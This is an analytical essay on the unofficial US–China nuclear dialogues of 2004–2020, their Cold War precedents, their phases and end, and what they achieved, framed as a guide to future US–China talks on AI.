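# US–China unofficial nuclear dialogues and what they predict for talks on AI

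## Unofficial dialogue and the US–China nuclear relationship

From 2004 to 2019, Americans and Chinese met once or twice a year to talk about nuclear weapons without speaking for their governments. The participants were academics, think-tank analysts, scientists, retired and serving military officers, and officials attending in a private capacity. In *Taking Stock*, a volume by participants from both countries, Roberts (2020) counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Roberts calls them "essentially the only game in town", since the two governments held very few nuclear meetings of their own. The main organizers were Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a think tank affiliated with the Chinese military, so the Beijing and Hawaii series can together be called the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue. The Pentagon's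 Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) spent about $5 million on the dialogue over fifteen years.

*Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) describes the purpose of the dialogues as improving mutual understanding and jump-starting official talks. Understanding improved, but sustained official talks never followed, and China went on to greatly enlarge its arsenal. The dialogues may have failed, or they may have done about as much as unofficial talks can do. Which is true also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because Washington and Beijing face some of the same questions there, including what each would disclose about its systems and whether experts who understand each other can influence their governments.

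### Three tracks

Diplomats classify these meetings by who attends. Track 1 means official talks between governments, and Track 2 means unofficial talks between academics, analysts and retired officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials and officers also attend, in a private capacity. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the US Defense Department, finds no hard-and-fast rule separating Track 1.5 from Track 2, and notes that people sometimes still say "Track 2" when a few officials are present. The Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue began close to Track 2 and became Track 1.5 as more officials joined.

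Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who worked on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and his colleague William Davidson coined the term "Track 2" in 1981. They meant an open-minded and often altruistic exchange, based on the belief that goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict. Wheeler treats this as an aspiration. Participants often come to advance their own views, and members of an American delegation may well contradict one another in front of their hosts. Chinese participants are also unofficial in a different sense from American ones. Their institutes all have some tie to China's national security organizations, and Americans do not know how closely the Communist Party directs what they say.

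### Deterrence between unequal forces

A hypothetical example illustrates two terms used in the dialogues, second-strike capability and mutual vulnerability. Country A has 1,000 warheads and country B has 20 missiles. A strikes first and destroys 18 of B's missiles, and B fires the remaining two at two of A's cities. If A's leaders expect this, they have little reason to strike, however large their advantage. B has a second-strike capability because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. A has one too, so the two countries are in a state of mutual vulnerability, meaning that each can retaliate whatever the other does first.

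Suppose A builds a missile defense that can stop five missiles. It would stop only five of B's 20 missiles if B fired them all, but it would stop both of the missiles that survived a first strike. B could respond by building more missiles, which produces an arms race. With 100 missiles, ten would survive a first strike and five would get through the defense. B could instead plan to fire early in a crisis, while it still has all 20 missiles, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first.

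In classic American use, strategic stability means that both of these pressures are low. Chinese participants often meant something broader. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed a chapter to Roberts's volume, describes the Chinese sense as closer to the general balance of military power, and Santoro found that it could cover all of foreign policy. He adds that no official document, including American ones, has ever defined the term. A Chinese expert also had some historical reason to distrust the term. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations kept the phrase but changed its substance so that arms reductions with Moscow would favor the United States.

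A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China makes this pledge, but the United States does not. If B makes it, B gives up the option of firing early, and its ability to retaliate then depends on how many of its missiles would survive an attack and get through A's defenses. Extended deterrence is the US promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Suppose A has made such a promise to C, a small neighbor of B. If B's army invades C, A may want to threaten nuclear use before B has used any nuclear weapon, so A cannot easily match B's pledge. The value of a no-first-use pledge became the subject of a long argument.

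### The scientists and the 1972 treaty

Unofficial nuclear talks are modeled on those of the Cold War, and the most cited case concerns missile defense. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries who then had almost no other chance to discuss security. A smaller US–Soviet study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, grew out of them. American scientists used both to argue against missile defenses like the one A built in the example. The physicist von Hippel (2013) summarizes their argument that such defenses would be futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would set off a race between offense and defense.

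Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet delegation, at first dismissed the idea. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann recalled presenting a paper on the subject with two colleagues who had worked on security in Washington. Over breakfast, Millionshchikov told them it was "completely crazy" and asked how Soviet scientists could tell the people of Moscow not to defend themselves. Gell-Mann's account fits the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Millionshchikov grew more sympathetic after further informal meetings with Americans that year.

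By December 1967 he was co-chairing a meeting in Moscow. The Soviet side had proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defenses and "keeping them thin". The American record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows how such an exchange worked. Seven Americans attended, including Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser a little over a year later. Other Soviet attendees sat in the back row and said nothing. Doty opened by saying that stability required both sides to have a secure second strike and neither to have a first-strike capability, and that the two groups needed a common view of the problem before they could usefully discuss specifics. Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, said he had once thought 100 to 200 rockets a sufficient deterrent for each side. George Rathjens explained that American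 missiles with multiple warheads were a response to Soviet defenses, and conceded that the United States might be overreacting.

On the first day, two Soviet participants said that the American position had changed. Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offense and defense together, which he said was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov called this a definite advance. But he also said that nothing could be resolved until the two governments had confidence in each other, and that he could not imagine an arms agreement while the Vietnam War threatened a military confrontation.

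In the official talks that followed, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for a year and a half before agreeing in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defense (Nazarkin, 2021). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend two sites, later reduced to one, and barred both from defending their whole territory.

It is hard to establish how much credit the scientists deserve. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, is confident that they radically changed the Soviet leadership's position. Rani, in the 2022 case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines the claim step by step and is more careful. There is strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds, but only weak evidence that they changed their government's position. Soviet leaders wanted an agreement with the United States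 and may already have concluded that missile defense would not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani considers this about as likely as the political scientist Evangelista's account in *Unarmed Forces*, in which the scientists' advice was crucial. Because of Soviet secrecy, there are few documents that could settle the matter. Soviet scientists credited the Americans in a 1983 open letter, but they were then seeking American allies against President Reagan's missile defense plans and had a reason to be generous.

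There is less doubt about where the ideas came from. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces them to a community of American experts who worked out the theory of arms control at home, saw their own government adopt it, and then spread it to the Soviet Union. Rani found no sign that the meetings generated new policy ideas. Adler also cites Johan Holst's observation that Westerners at earlier East–West arms control meetings often expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". Unofficial dialogue was, to a considerable extent, a way for Americans to teach their counterparts.

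### Five assumptions

Stated as claims that evidence from China could support or undermine, the Cold War method comes to this:

1. Contact creates a shared vocabulary. Doty wanted a common view before anything else, and Kubbig credits the meetings with Soviet adoption of an approach to arms control that had been quite alien to Moscow. If the claim holds for China, years of meetings should have left the two sides using their main terms in the same sense, or at least knowing exactly where the senses differ.

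2. Technical argument can change positions. Millionshchikov is the best evidence for it. For China the harder test is whether a government moved after an exchange of calculations, since an expert can change his mind and have no effect on policy.

3. Small working-level measures build trust upward. The clearest example came in 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed to set up seismic stations near the main nuclear test sites of both countries. In less than two months American seismologists were taking data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometers from the Soviet site. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, an article of 1989, judged the political impact "rather big". He had helped to arrange the project, and his account also shows how much it owed to the top: Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the physicist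 who championed the stations had a personal relationship with him.

4. Disclosure can come before trust. The seismic stations are again the best case, because Moscow let foreigners collect data near a secret site before any treaty obliged it to. The missile defense case offers much less. Rani found no evidence that the two governments used Pugwash to share information about their plans. In 2014, ten years into the US–China meetings, Wheeler warned that unofficial talks were unlikely to close gaps in knowledge where China wished to conceal something. Of the five assumptions this one had the thinnest support in the Cold War record.

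5. Unofficial talks prepare official ones. Wiesner suggested in Moscow that if the scientists could agree on how to start, each group might write to its own government. He also said that Washington was already willing to talk officially, so the scientists may have been clearing a path that governments had chosen. An official negotiation is in any case no proof of goodwill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use such talks to pursue a competitive advantage. The minimum test for China is whether Beijing agreed to sustained Track 1 talks, and whether the unofficial meetings had anything to do with its decision.

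### The starting point in 2004

Kubbig proposed taking the method to China as early as 1996. He called the parallels with US–Soviet relations at the start of the 1960s "striking", but conceded that common political interests with Beijing would be hard to identify.

The American nuclear force was much larger than China's. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* from CSBA, a Washington defense think tank. The United States had not yet reached that target in 2004, so its force was still above that range. China published no count, but it had a few hundred warheads at most. If China had 300 and the United States had 1,700, the ratio would be almost six to one, and the real gap was almost certainly wider. Yao writes that this "huge asymmetry" kept nuclear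 weapons from becoming a central American concern in the relationship until about 2005.

Chinese experts did not regard the number of weapons as the main problem. They told the Americans that the Chinese military's official dictionary defines parity as mutual vulnerability, regardless of how many weapons each side has. By Wiesner's old standard, China's force was already roughly the right size to deter an attack, provided that enough of it would survive a first strike and get through missile defenses. The Cold War precedent on missile defense was awkward. In Moscow in 1967, Jack Ruina, another of the Americans, had explained that the thin missile defense his government planned would not work against the Soviet Union and was meant for a small nuclear power such as China. The 1972 treaty limited such systems until the United States withdrew in 2002, two years before the dialogue with China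 began.

Santoro writes that the United States and China "never have had" an arms control relationship, and earlier attempts at contact had gone badly. Exchanges between their nuclear weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American allegations of Chinese spying. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it was a mistake, but many Chinese believed it was deliberate. In early 2002, a leaked text said to be the Pentagon's classified nuclear review listed China among the countries for which the United States prepared nuclear targeting plans. Wheeler describes these incidents and the lack of any reliable military channel as the background to the Pentagon's decision to pay for unofficial talks.

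In Singapore in June 2006, Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, said the Pentagon's goal was to "demystify us to them, and have them demystify them to us". Roberts presents mutual "demystification" as the aim that led the Defense Department to fund the dialogue, although Rumsfeld first used the phrase in public in October 2005, a year and a half after the first meeting in Beijing. The aim was modest by Cold War standards. Demystification requires a common vocabulary and some disclosure, but neither side has to change its position and the two governments don't have to negotiate.

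## The main nuclear dialogue, 2004 to 2020, and its partial revival

The proposal for the dialogue came from outside the US government. In 1998 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, set up a study group on China and nuclear weapons, and its 2000 report recommended deeper talks. Two series of unofficial meetings already existed. American and Chinese scientists had met under the US National Academies since 1988, and the State Department had sponsored a series of conferences in Monterey, California, since 1998. Both series dealt mainly with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, rather than with how the American and Chinese arsenals affected each other.

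In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, convened an informal roundtable in Beijing on that subject, with deterrence among the topics. Roberts recalls that it went well enough for Gill and other participants to press in Washington for a regular series. The George W. Bush administration agreed to pay for one.

### Hosts, money and rules

The first round met in Beijing on April 19 and 20, 2004, with 29 participants. CSIS organized the American side for a couple of years before Pacific Forum, then its Pacific arm, took over. Pacific Forum worked with the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, on the Hawaii meetings, which began in 2005. CFISS hosted the Beijing rounds. By 2014 a second Chinese institute, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is affiliated with the foreign ministry,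 had co-hosted three of the Hawaii rounds. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) says that CACDA's co-hosting raised the level of the Chinese participants and won support for discussing certain topics.

DTRA's $5 million works out to roughly $230,000 a meeting, which is very little for the Pentagon. But according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), a review by two long-time participants, almost all of the dialogue's money came from DTRA, so a single agency could end it. DTRA also paid for research, and the organizers planned the meetings around it. An analyst could study a topic raised at one meeting and bring something new to the next. Roberts thinks this kept the dialogue moving in its middle years and that the dialogue slowed partly because the research stopped.

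The meetings were off the record and closed to the press. The two sides agreed on a brief news release, and the organizers asked participants not to quote anyone by name. The American organizers published summaries that refer to speakers as "our Chinese speaker" or "one US participant". Some summaries include the agenda with the presenters' names, so readers may be able to identify some of the speakers.

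Although everyone attended in a private capacity, Santoro and Gromoll write that nobody on either side thought they could say whatever they liked. The organizers consulted the State and Defense Departments before each round about its timing, its substance and the messages Washington wanted to send, and reported back afterwards. Glosny and colleagues write that officials on both sides helped choose topics and that both governments received reports.

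In the first rounds, participants presented formal papers and took questions, and the Chinese arrived with prepared talking points. The regulars needed three to five years to trust one another enough to skip the talking points or hurry through them. The organizers added breakout groups, in which a smaller group discussed one problem, and tabletop exercises, in which participants played out an imagined crisis. Santoro and Gromoll found both especially useful for getting the Chinese to speak freely, and they valued corridor conversations at least as much.

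The two locations came to serve different purposes. The Beijing rounds took place every second year until 2008 and roughly every year after that. They were larger, with more senior participants, and CFISS used them to arrange meetings for the Americans with high-ranking officers and diplomats. The Hawaii rounds drew a larger share of academics and discussed concepts and scenarios in more depth. Roberts notes that Hawaii also had the advantage that both delegations were jet-lagged.

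### Two accounts of its phases

Yao and Roberts each divide the dialogue into three phases, but they disagree about when it began to deteriorate. Yao describes an exploring phase until 2008, a thriving phase from 2009 and a declining phase from 2017. She attributes the change in 2009 to President Obama, who had endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons and soon reduced their role in American policy. The two governments had also tried an official seminar in 2008 but failed to hold the second session, so only the unofficial meetings remained.

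Attendance at the Beijing rounds then grew from under 30 to over 80. The Chinese side came to include diplomats, weapons scientists, nuclear industry officials and serving officers, some from the missile force now called the Rocket Force. The Americans brought senior officials and retired four-star commanders. Yao singles out two presentations from these years. In one, an American explained how the United States and Russia verify disarmament. In the other, Hu Side, whom she calls China's top nuclear scientist, briefed the Americans on the modernization of China's arsenal.

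Roberts calls his phases familiarization, exploration and an erosion of momentum. He gives few dates, but the second phase had begun by 2008, when the Chinese let the Americans see that Beijing was arguing over its no-first-use pledge. He first noticed the dialogue's limits in 2009, when Yao's golden age begins. By then the participants had compiled a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but found that leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them officially. The meetings also grew repetitive, because newcomers needed to hear the basics again and the regulars had already defined the main disagreements. In 2015 the Americans spoke of a "closing window of opportunity".

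Both accounts can be right, because Yao describes who came and how well they talked, while Roberts looks at what the meetings led to. The conference reports support Yao's description, showing that the 2014 and 2015 rounds were among the best attended and most relaxed of the series. But the dialogue may also have been slowing before relations collapsed. The Hawaii round of June 2014 was the eighth, and Yao counts eleven in all, two of them in 2018 and 2019. If both counts are right, only one Hawaii round took place in the nearly four years between June 2014 and April 2018.

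### Oahu in 2014 and Beijing in 2015

The round on Oahu, from June 8 to 10, 2014, took place just after the US Justice Department had indicted Chinese officers over cyber operations. Defense officials from the two countries had also traded accusations at a conference in Singapore. The Americans expected a confrontation and were surprised by how little there was. More than 25 Americans and 13 Chinese attended, and the Chinese delegation was the largest yet to come to Hawaii. Four panels covered the wider nuclear environment, the modernization of each side's forces, crises and escalation, and missile defense.

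The participants then split into three groups to examine nine confidence-building measures, small cooperative steps meant to reduce suspicion. One proposal was for the two countries to visit each other's missile defense sites, and another was to let Chinese experts join a mock version of the inspections that Americans and Russians carry out under their treaties. Each group took three measures, listed each side's arguments for and against them, and considered which the two governments might take up.

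One of the nine was a draft joint statement on escalation that an American had proposed in Beijing seven months earlier. In it, each country would acknowledge that a conventional attack on parts of its nuclear forces, including an attack in space or through computer networks, could justify nuclear retaliation. Each would also say that it understood the danger of attacking the other's nuclear forces in this way and that it intended not to do so.

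The Chinese worried about the first part because, if conventional attacks could justify a nuclear response, China would seem to be giving up its no-first-use pledge. The Americans worried that the third part, a pledge not to attack nuclear missiles, would give China a reason to place its conventional missiles among them, since the pledge would then protect both. Both sides disliked limiting what they could do in a war, and both thought it odd to draft rules for fighting each other while their presidents were promising cooperation. Glosny and colleagues record a compromise that dropped the justification and the pledge. Both countries would instead acknowledge that they understood the escalation risk of conventional attacks on each other's nuclear systems. The participants had agreed on a serious problem, but they could not commit their governments, and the agreement would not have required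 either government to do anything.

The next Beijing round was planned for November 2014, but CFISS asked for a delay because of preparations for a summit between Obama and Xi Jinping. The round was held on February 9 and 10, 2015. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) puts attendance at about 80 and lists 21 Chinese participants from the nuclear weapons laboratory, the foreign and defense ministries, military academies, think tanks and a university. Qian Lihua, a Chinese major general who had run the defense ministry's foreign affairs office, and Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US Director of National Intelligence, gave the opening remarks. Sessions covered the strategic landscape, the nuclear side of what Xi called a "new type of major country relations", stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, strategic stability and crisis management.

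The agenda bluntly listed, under nonproliferation, the question "Why is cooperation on nonproliferation so often transactional?" The Americans meant that Beijing helped only when it got something in return. In the session they repeated the charge and said, as an example, that organizations inside China were helping North Korea sell weapons technology to Iran and others. The Chinese denied it and said Washington was the one that had lost enthusiasm for export controls. They also brought up the American decision to trade in nuclear technology with India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

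That afternoon the meeting split into one group on North Korea and one on Iran. Both sides called the North Korea discussion the "best ever" on the subject. They shared the same fears, chiefly that North Korea would sell its technology or have a nuclear accident. The Chinese speaker proposed that the two countries agree on a common position in case of another nuclear or missile test, and some of his colleagues were open to agreeing on red lines. The Chinese did not rule out discussing a joint response if North Korea passed on its technology. But unlike some of the Americans, they did not expect the North Korean regime to collapse, and they still wanted to revive the six-nation talks, which the Americans had given up on. The Iran discussion was polite but less productive.

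The group on North Korea may have done so well because it was discussing a third country's weapons, so neither side had to defend its own. The session on the US–China relationship itself was harder. An American speaker warned that patience in Washington was running out and asked for official nuclear talks. The Chinese participants answered that conditions were not ripe, and some senior participants doubted that officials would ever have time for a discussion as "rich" as theirs. They meant this as praise for the dialogue, but it was also an argument against official talks.

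### Washington, March 2017

More than 40 people met in Washington on March 22 and 23, 2017, two months after President Trump took office. *In Search of Organizing Principle* (Cossa 2017) explains that the meeting would normally have been in Beijing that winter, but the participants wanted a sense of the new administration, and it was a politically sensitive time in China. The Americans described three camps in their own debate. One wanted to both engage and contain China, another wanted to cooperate where possible while steering China's choices, and the third wanted to strike a bargain because it saw American power as in relative decline. They said opinion was moving toward the first camp.

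The Chinese participants mainly wanted to know what would change. They asked whether the coming review of American nuclear policy would keep the phrase "strategic stability". If it did not, they said, Beijing might conclude that the United States was seeking nuclear superiority. The same experts had resisted the phrase in the early rounds as a Cold War relic. Santoro and Gromoll note that the administration soon dropped it. Participants spent part of the meeting arguing angrily about an American missile defense radar in South Korea, but one Chinese participant said candidly that his own government should define its "core interests" more precisely. He thought only China's territorial waters in the South China Sea qualified, not the whole sea.

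Santoro and Gromoll list reports up to the eleventh Beijing round, whose report was published in January 2018. Their list includes the Washington meeting but gives it no number, so the usual count of 22 leaves it out. The meeting had the same organizers, sponsor and subject as the others, and including it brings the total to 23.

### How the dialogue ended

The Hawaii round went ahead in April 2018. Late that summer, the Chinese side said it was not ready to hold the Beijing round planned for the autumn. According to Yao, it cited new American sanctions on the Chinese military's weapons procurement department and its head. No Beijing round took place that year.

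The last round met in Hawaii in 2019, without any officers from the Rocket Force. Yao dates it to June, and Santoro and Gromoll date it to May. May is more likely, since Santoro helped organize the dialogue and he and Gromoll worked from its written reports. The Chinese side did not commit to a round in Beijing that autumn. DTRA consulted other parts of the US government and gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule. In the meantime, academics from both countries held a smaller Track 2 meeting in Beijing. The deadline passed without a new date, and DTRA formally ended the dialogue.

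This sequence explains why the participants give different years for the end of the dialogue. Roberts writes that DTRA terminated its support in 2019, Santoro and Gromoll write that the American side "suspended" the dialogue in 2019, and Yao writes that DTRA terminated it in March 2020. The American side decided in 2019 to stop unless Beijing offered a date, and the formal termination came in March 2020. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had begun in China, so even a willing host would have found it very hard to arrange a meeting in Beijing that spring.

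Yao lists four reasons that the Americans gave the Chinese side:

- CFISS had not responded adequately to repeated requests for another Beijing round.
- China's secrecy and the growth of its arsenal called for official talks.
- The dialogue had failed to produce them.
- Fewer senior Chinese were attending, which made the meetings less valuable.

Roberts gives a fuller account of the discussion inside the US government. Each round seemed to yield fewer new insights. Washington had threatened for years to stop the unofficial talks if Beijing kept refusing official ones, and some officials thought it had to carry out the threat. DTRA also wanted the money for dialogues with allies and partners.

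The Chinese participants put more weight on the political climate. They pointed to the Trump administration's combative approach, and Yao adds that sanctions, visa problems and harassment at American airports had made people reluctant to travel. They also thought that the unofficial talks were useful to both countries, and that Washington had made a mistake in giving them up to pursue official talks it had no realistic chance of getting.

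The Chinese had the better argument on tactics. A threat to end the dialogue could work only if China valued the meetings more than it disliked official talks, and it had just let two rounds in Beijing lapse. By late 2020 the United States had lost its main unofficial channel on nuclear weapons without getting official talks. The American case is stronger on how much was lost. If senior officers no longer came and each round repeated the last, the United States was not giving up much.

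### The 2020 workshop and the 2024 talks

Six months after the termination, about a dozen experts from each country met by video on September 21 and 22, 2020, to review the dialogue. Roberts's center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, organized the workshop with CACDA. Most regular participants attended, including Yao, Li Bin of Tsinghua University, Santoro and Cossa. The group agreed on the dialogue's three phases and broadly on its benefits, but disagreed about why it had lost momentum.

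Both groups wanted to resume the dialogue, but not simply to restart the old meetings. The Chinese proposed joint work on crisis management, ways to verify future treaties and what a stable relationship might look like, and suggested publishing some of it jointly. Pacific Forum and CACDA had already helped to publish a joint study in 2012. One senior Chinese participant said that Beijing had asked its think tanks to suggest topics for talks with the United States. Others doubted that official talks could start while Washington's purpose was to draw China into arms control. The American election was six weeks away, so the Americans could only guess what their government would do.

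The participants did not meet in person again to discuss nuclear weapons in detail until March 2024, when a small group met in Shanghai for two days. Reuters reported on the Track 2 meeting that June. About half a dozen Americans attended, along with a Chinese group of scholars and analysts that included several former military officers. The revival was modest compared with the 2015 meeting in Beijing, which had 80 participants, including serving officers and officials.

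Reuters's main finding concerned Taiwan. The Americans had said they worried that China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it was losing a war over the island. Santoro, who organized the American side, told Reuters that the Chinese were "absolutely convinced" they could win such a war without nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because the Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing and the Chinese replied that it would not lose. In the first years of the dialogue, Chinese experts also thought a war over Taiwan was unlikely to turn nuclear, but their reason then was that the United States would be the side tempted to escalate and would fear Chinese retaliation. By 2024 their reason was China's conventional strength.

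## The case that the dialogues worked

The people who knew the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue best think it worked. Roberts writes that it exceeded expectations, and Yao calls it "successful and fruitful". Santoro and Gromoll call it a "win-win" in which China received more information but the United States received rarer information. Most of what the Americans explained, such as their missile defense programs and the Pentagon's nuclear policy reviews, was already public, while China published very little comparable material.

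Roberts lists ten accomplishments. By his account the Americans:

- learned the content and logic of China's nuclear strategy, and which organizations have a say in it
- explained American strategy to China's experts
- found and countered misperceptions on both sides
- brought the two sides' thinking closer on some issues without signaling appeasement
- reinforced American messages about deterrence, assurance and competition
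- informed American policy, partly by floating trial ideas
- informed Chinese policy by helping experts give their leaders context
- built a community across both countries with a shared vocabulary and habits of cooperation
- helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly
- helped to train the next generation of experts.

He also lists four disappointments. The two sides never agreed on what endangered strategic stability or how to reduce the danger. They did not develop a realistic and positive vision of their future military relationship. Official talks did not start, and many promising topics went unexplored.

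Most of the accomplishments Roberts lists concern what people know. Two are influences on policy that he claims, but he undercuts the American one by writing that US policy "has not been adaptive" to what Americans learned at the meetings. He also reports that the Chinese took in American warnings but widely dismissed American assurances, so his claim about reinforcing messages is only partly right. The disappointments he lists mostly concern matters that required agreement between the two sides. Someone who thinks the dialogue was meant to produce agreement could accept both lists and still call it a failure.

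### Agreeing on the words

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the participants spent four to five years, nearly a third of the time the dialogue ran, reaching a common understanding of basic concepts. "Deterrence" was the hardest concept to agree on. Americans used it to mean preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Many of the Chinese participants took it to mean using threats to force a country to do something, which is closer to blackmail. They would look alarmed when an American spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence".

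*Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Li, 2011) traces part of the trouble to the Chinese word *weishe*. China's weapons scientists use it to mean deterrence, following translations of Western books and United Nations documents, while most of the Chinese military uses it to mean coercion. A Chinese delegation that included both scientists and officers could therefore disagree about what the word meant even before it was translated.

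But the two sides also disagreed about substance, which a better translation would not settle. In the early rounds, Roberts recalls, Chinese experts denied that the two countries were in a deterrence relationship at all. They called China's strategy "counter-deterrence", meaning that its weapons threatened nobody and only made an enemy's nuclear threats less effective. In the earlier example of countries A and B, an American would say that B's 20 missiles deter A, while a Chinese expert would say that they stop A from bullying B. Both are describing the same missiles, but in the Chinese expert's description A is making the threats.

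The term "strategic stability" made Chinese participants wonder whether Washington wanted to preserve the status quo and hold back China's rise. They later explained that when President Obama invited Beijing to official nuclear talks, they had not fully understood what the Americans wanted to discuss.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies and its counterpart, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, began a separate project to write a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms. Wheeler names five Americans and ten Chinese in the two working groups, which exchanged drafts by email and met three times. They published about 1,000 terms in Washington and Beijing in 2008. Most definitions are about a sentence long, which is enough for a piece of equipment but not for an idea like deterrence. Wheeler thinks this made the discussions about the definitions useful.

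A more serious limitation was that the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called, still did not fully accept the glossary in 2011, according to Li. The scientists had written down their own usage, which differed from that of the officers who operated the missiles.

The clearest case in the record of unofficial work leading to official work is the effort to define nuclear terms. The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including China, have held regular talks since 2009, and China led a working group on a five-power glossary. Chinese participants told Americans several times that the unofficial bilingual glossary and the sessions on definitions at the Pentagon-funded meetings had helped prepare for the official one. It was an easy case, though, because China can define nuclear terms without disclosing anything about its forces.

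The participants learned where the American and Chinese meanings of strategic stability differed, though they never agreed on a single definition. Knowing the differences meets the lower of the Cold War method's two standards for a shared vocabulary. It would also have saved time in official talks, but none took place.

### What each side had wrong

The argument among the Chinese experts in 2008 showed that China's nuclear policy was more than a few slogans, contrary to what Americans who had not studied it tended to think. The American participants learned that a high-level review had considered whether to keep the no-first-use pledge, drop it or attach conditions to it, and that China's leaders had decided to keep it. From about then on, Santoro and Gromoll write, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with one another at the meetings. The American organizers reported that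 the 2011 Hawaii round included more discussion of internal Chinese deliberations than any earlier meeting.

Wheeler thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to judge how closely a disagreement in the dialogues matched the one inside the Chinese government. The 2008 exchange was good evidence that Beijing had reopened a question Americans might have assumed was closed, but much weaker evidence of how Beijing would answer it.

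The participants also discovered that they had opposite expectations about a war over Taiwan. Each side thought the other would have to decide whether to escalate to nuclear weapons. Each also thought that it had more at stake and that its threats were therefore more believable. Learning this gave each side a reason to doubt that its threats would work as planned, though it did not resolve the disagreement.

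The most striking correction concerned satellites. Chinese participants argued that attacking American satellites would calm a conflict. They reasoned that US forces depend so heavily on satellites, even in a conventional war, that losing them quickly would force the United States to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could, in some circumstances, warrant a nuclear response. Some American satellites support both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Santoro and Gromoll call this a "revelatory moment" and say that both sides then began to take the links between space, cyber and nuclear conflict much more seriously.

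This is probably the best argument for the dialogue. If Chinese leaders believed that hitting satellites would end a crisis, they might do it and start a much larger war. Preventing one such mistake would be worth far more than the dialogue cost.

But the benefit depends on the message reaching people who make Chinese war plans, and Santoro and Gromoll offer no evidence that it did. Rani found the same gap in the Cold War case, but there the scientists had clearly changed their minds. It is uncertain whether the Chinese did, because Santoro and Gromoll write that they seemed incredulous, which could mean that they were shocked to learn something or that they did not believe it.

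In the later rounds, the Americans said they were worried about China keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, because an attack on the conventional missiles could hit the nuclear ones. The Chinese replied that this worry made them more confident in the decision to put the missiles together, which was the opposite of what the Americans wanted. The Chinese understood the American fear and considered it useful to China.

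### The growth of China's expert community

Roberts recalls that in 2004 China's experts were ready to defend their country's nuclear policy but knew little about the issues between the two militaries or the concepts Americans used to discuss them. By 2020 China had more experts, and they were more sophisticated. Many were young or came from institutions new to the subject. The United States had replaced the experts who left the field, but the number of American experts had not grown.

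The Chinese community began with nuclear weapons scientists. In the late 1980s the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing started sending scientists to international meetings. They chose technical subjects at first, such as the consequences of nuclear war and ways to verify reductions, because they could discuss these with graphs and formulas. Scientists from Italy, the United States and elsewhere helped the Chinese institutes apply for foundation grants to hold their own meetings and train students.

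Young Chinese scientists then studied arms control abroad, at Princeton, MIT, Stanford, the University of Maryland, the Union of Concerned Scientists (an American advocacy group) and Sandia (a US nuclear weapons laboratory). Li writes that by 2011 most of them had important roles in China's nuclear dialogues. His own career followed this path. He earned his doctorate at the Beijing institute, ran its Program for Science and National Security Studies, held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton, and served on China's delegation to the nuclear test ban negotiations before becoming a professor at Tsinghua.

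Chinese scientists began meeting regularly with a committee of the US National Academies in 1988. The committee had been holding similar talks with Soviet scientists since 1981, and its meetings with the Chinese were still going on in 2020. The Monterey conferences lasted until 2016.

Contact between the weapons laboratories went further and ended badly. In 1991 China invited scientists from the American laboratories to visit its nuclear weapons facilities. The US State and Energy Departments began setting up a formal program in 1994, and the heads of the major American laboratories led delegations. Wheeler dates the formal exchanges to 1994–1998 and Roberts to 1996–1998, probably because Roberts leaves out the time spent organizing them.

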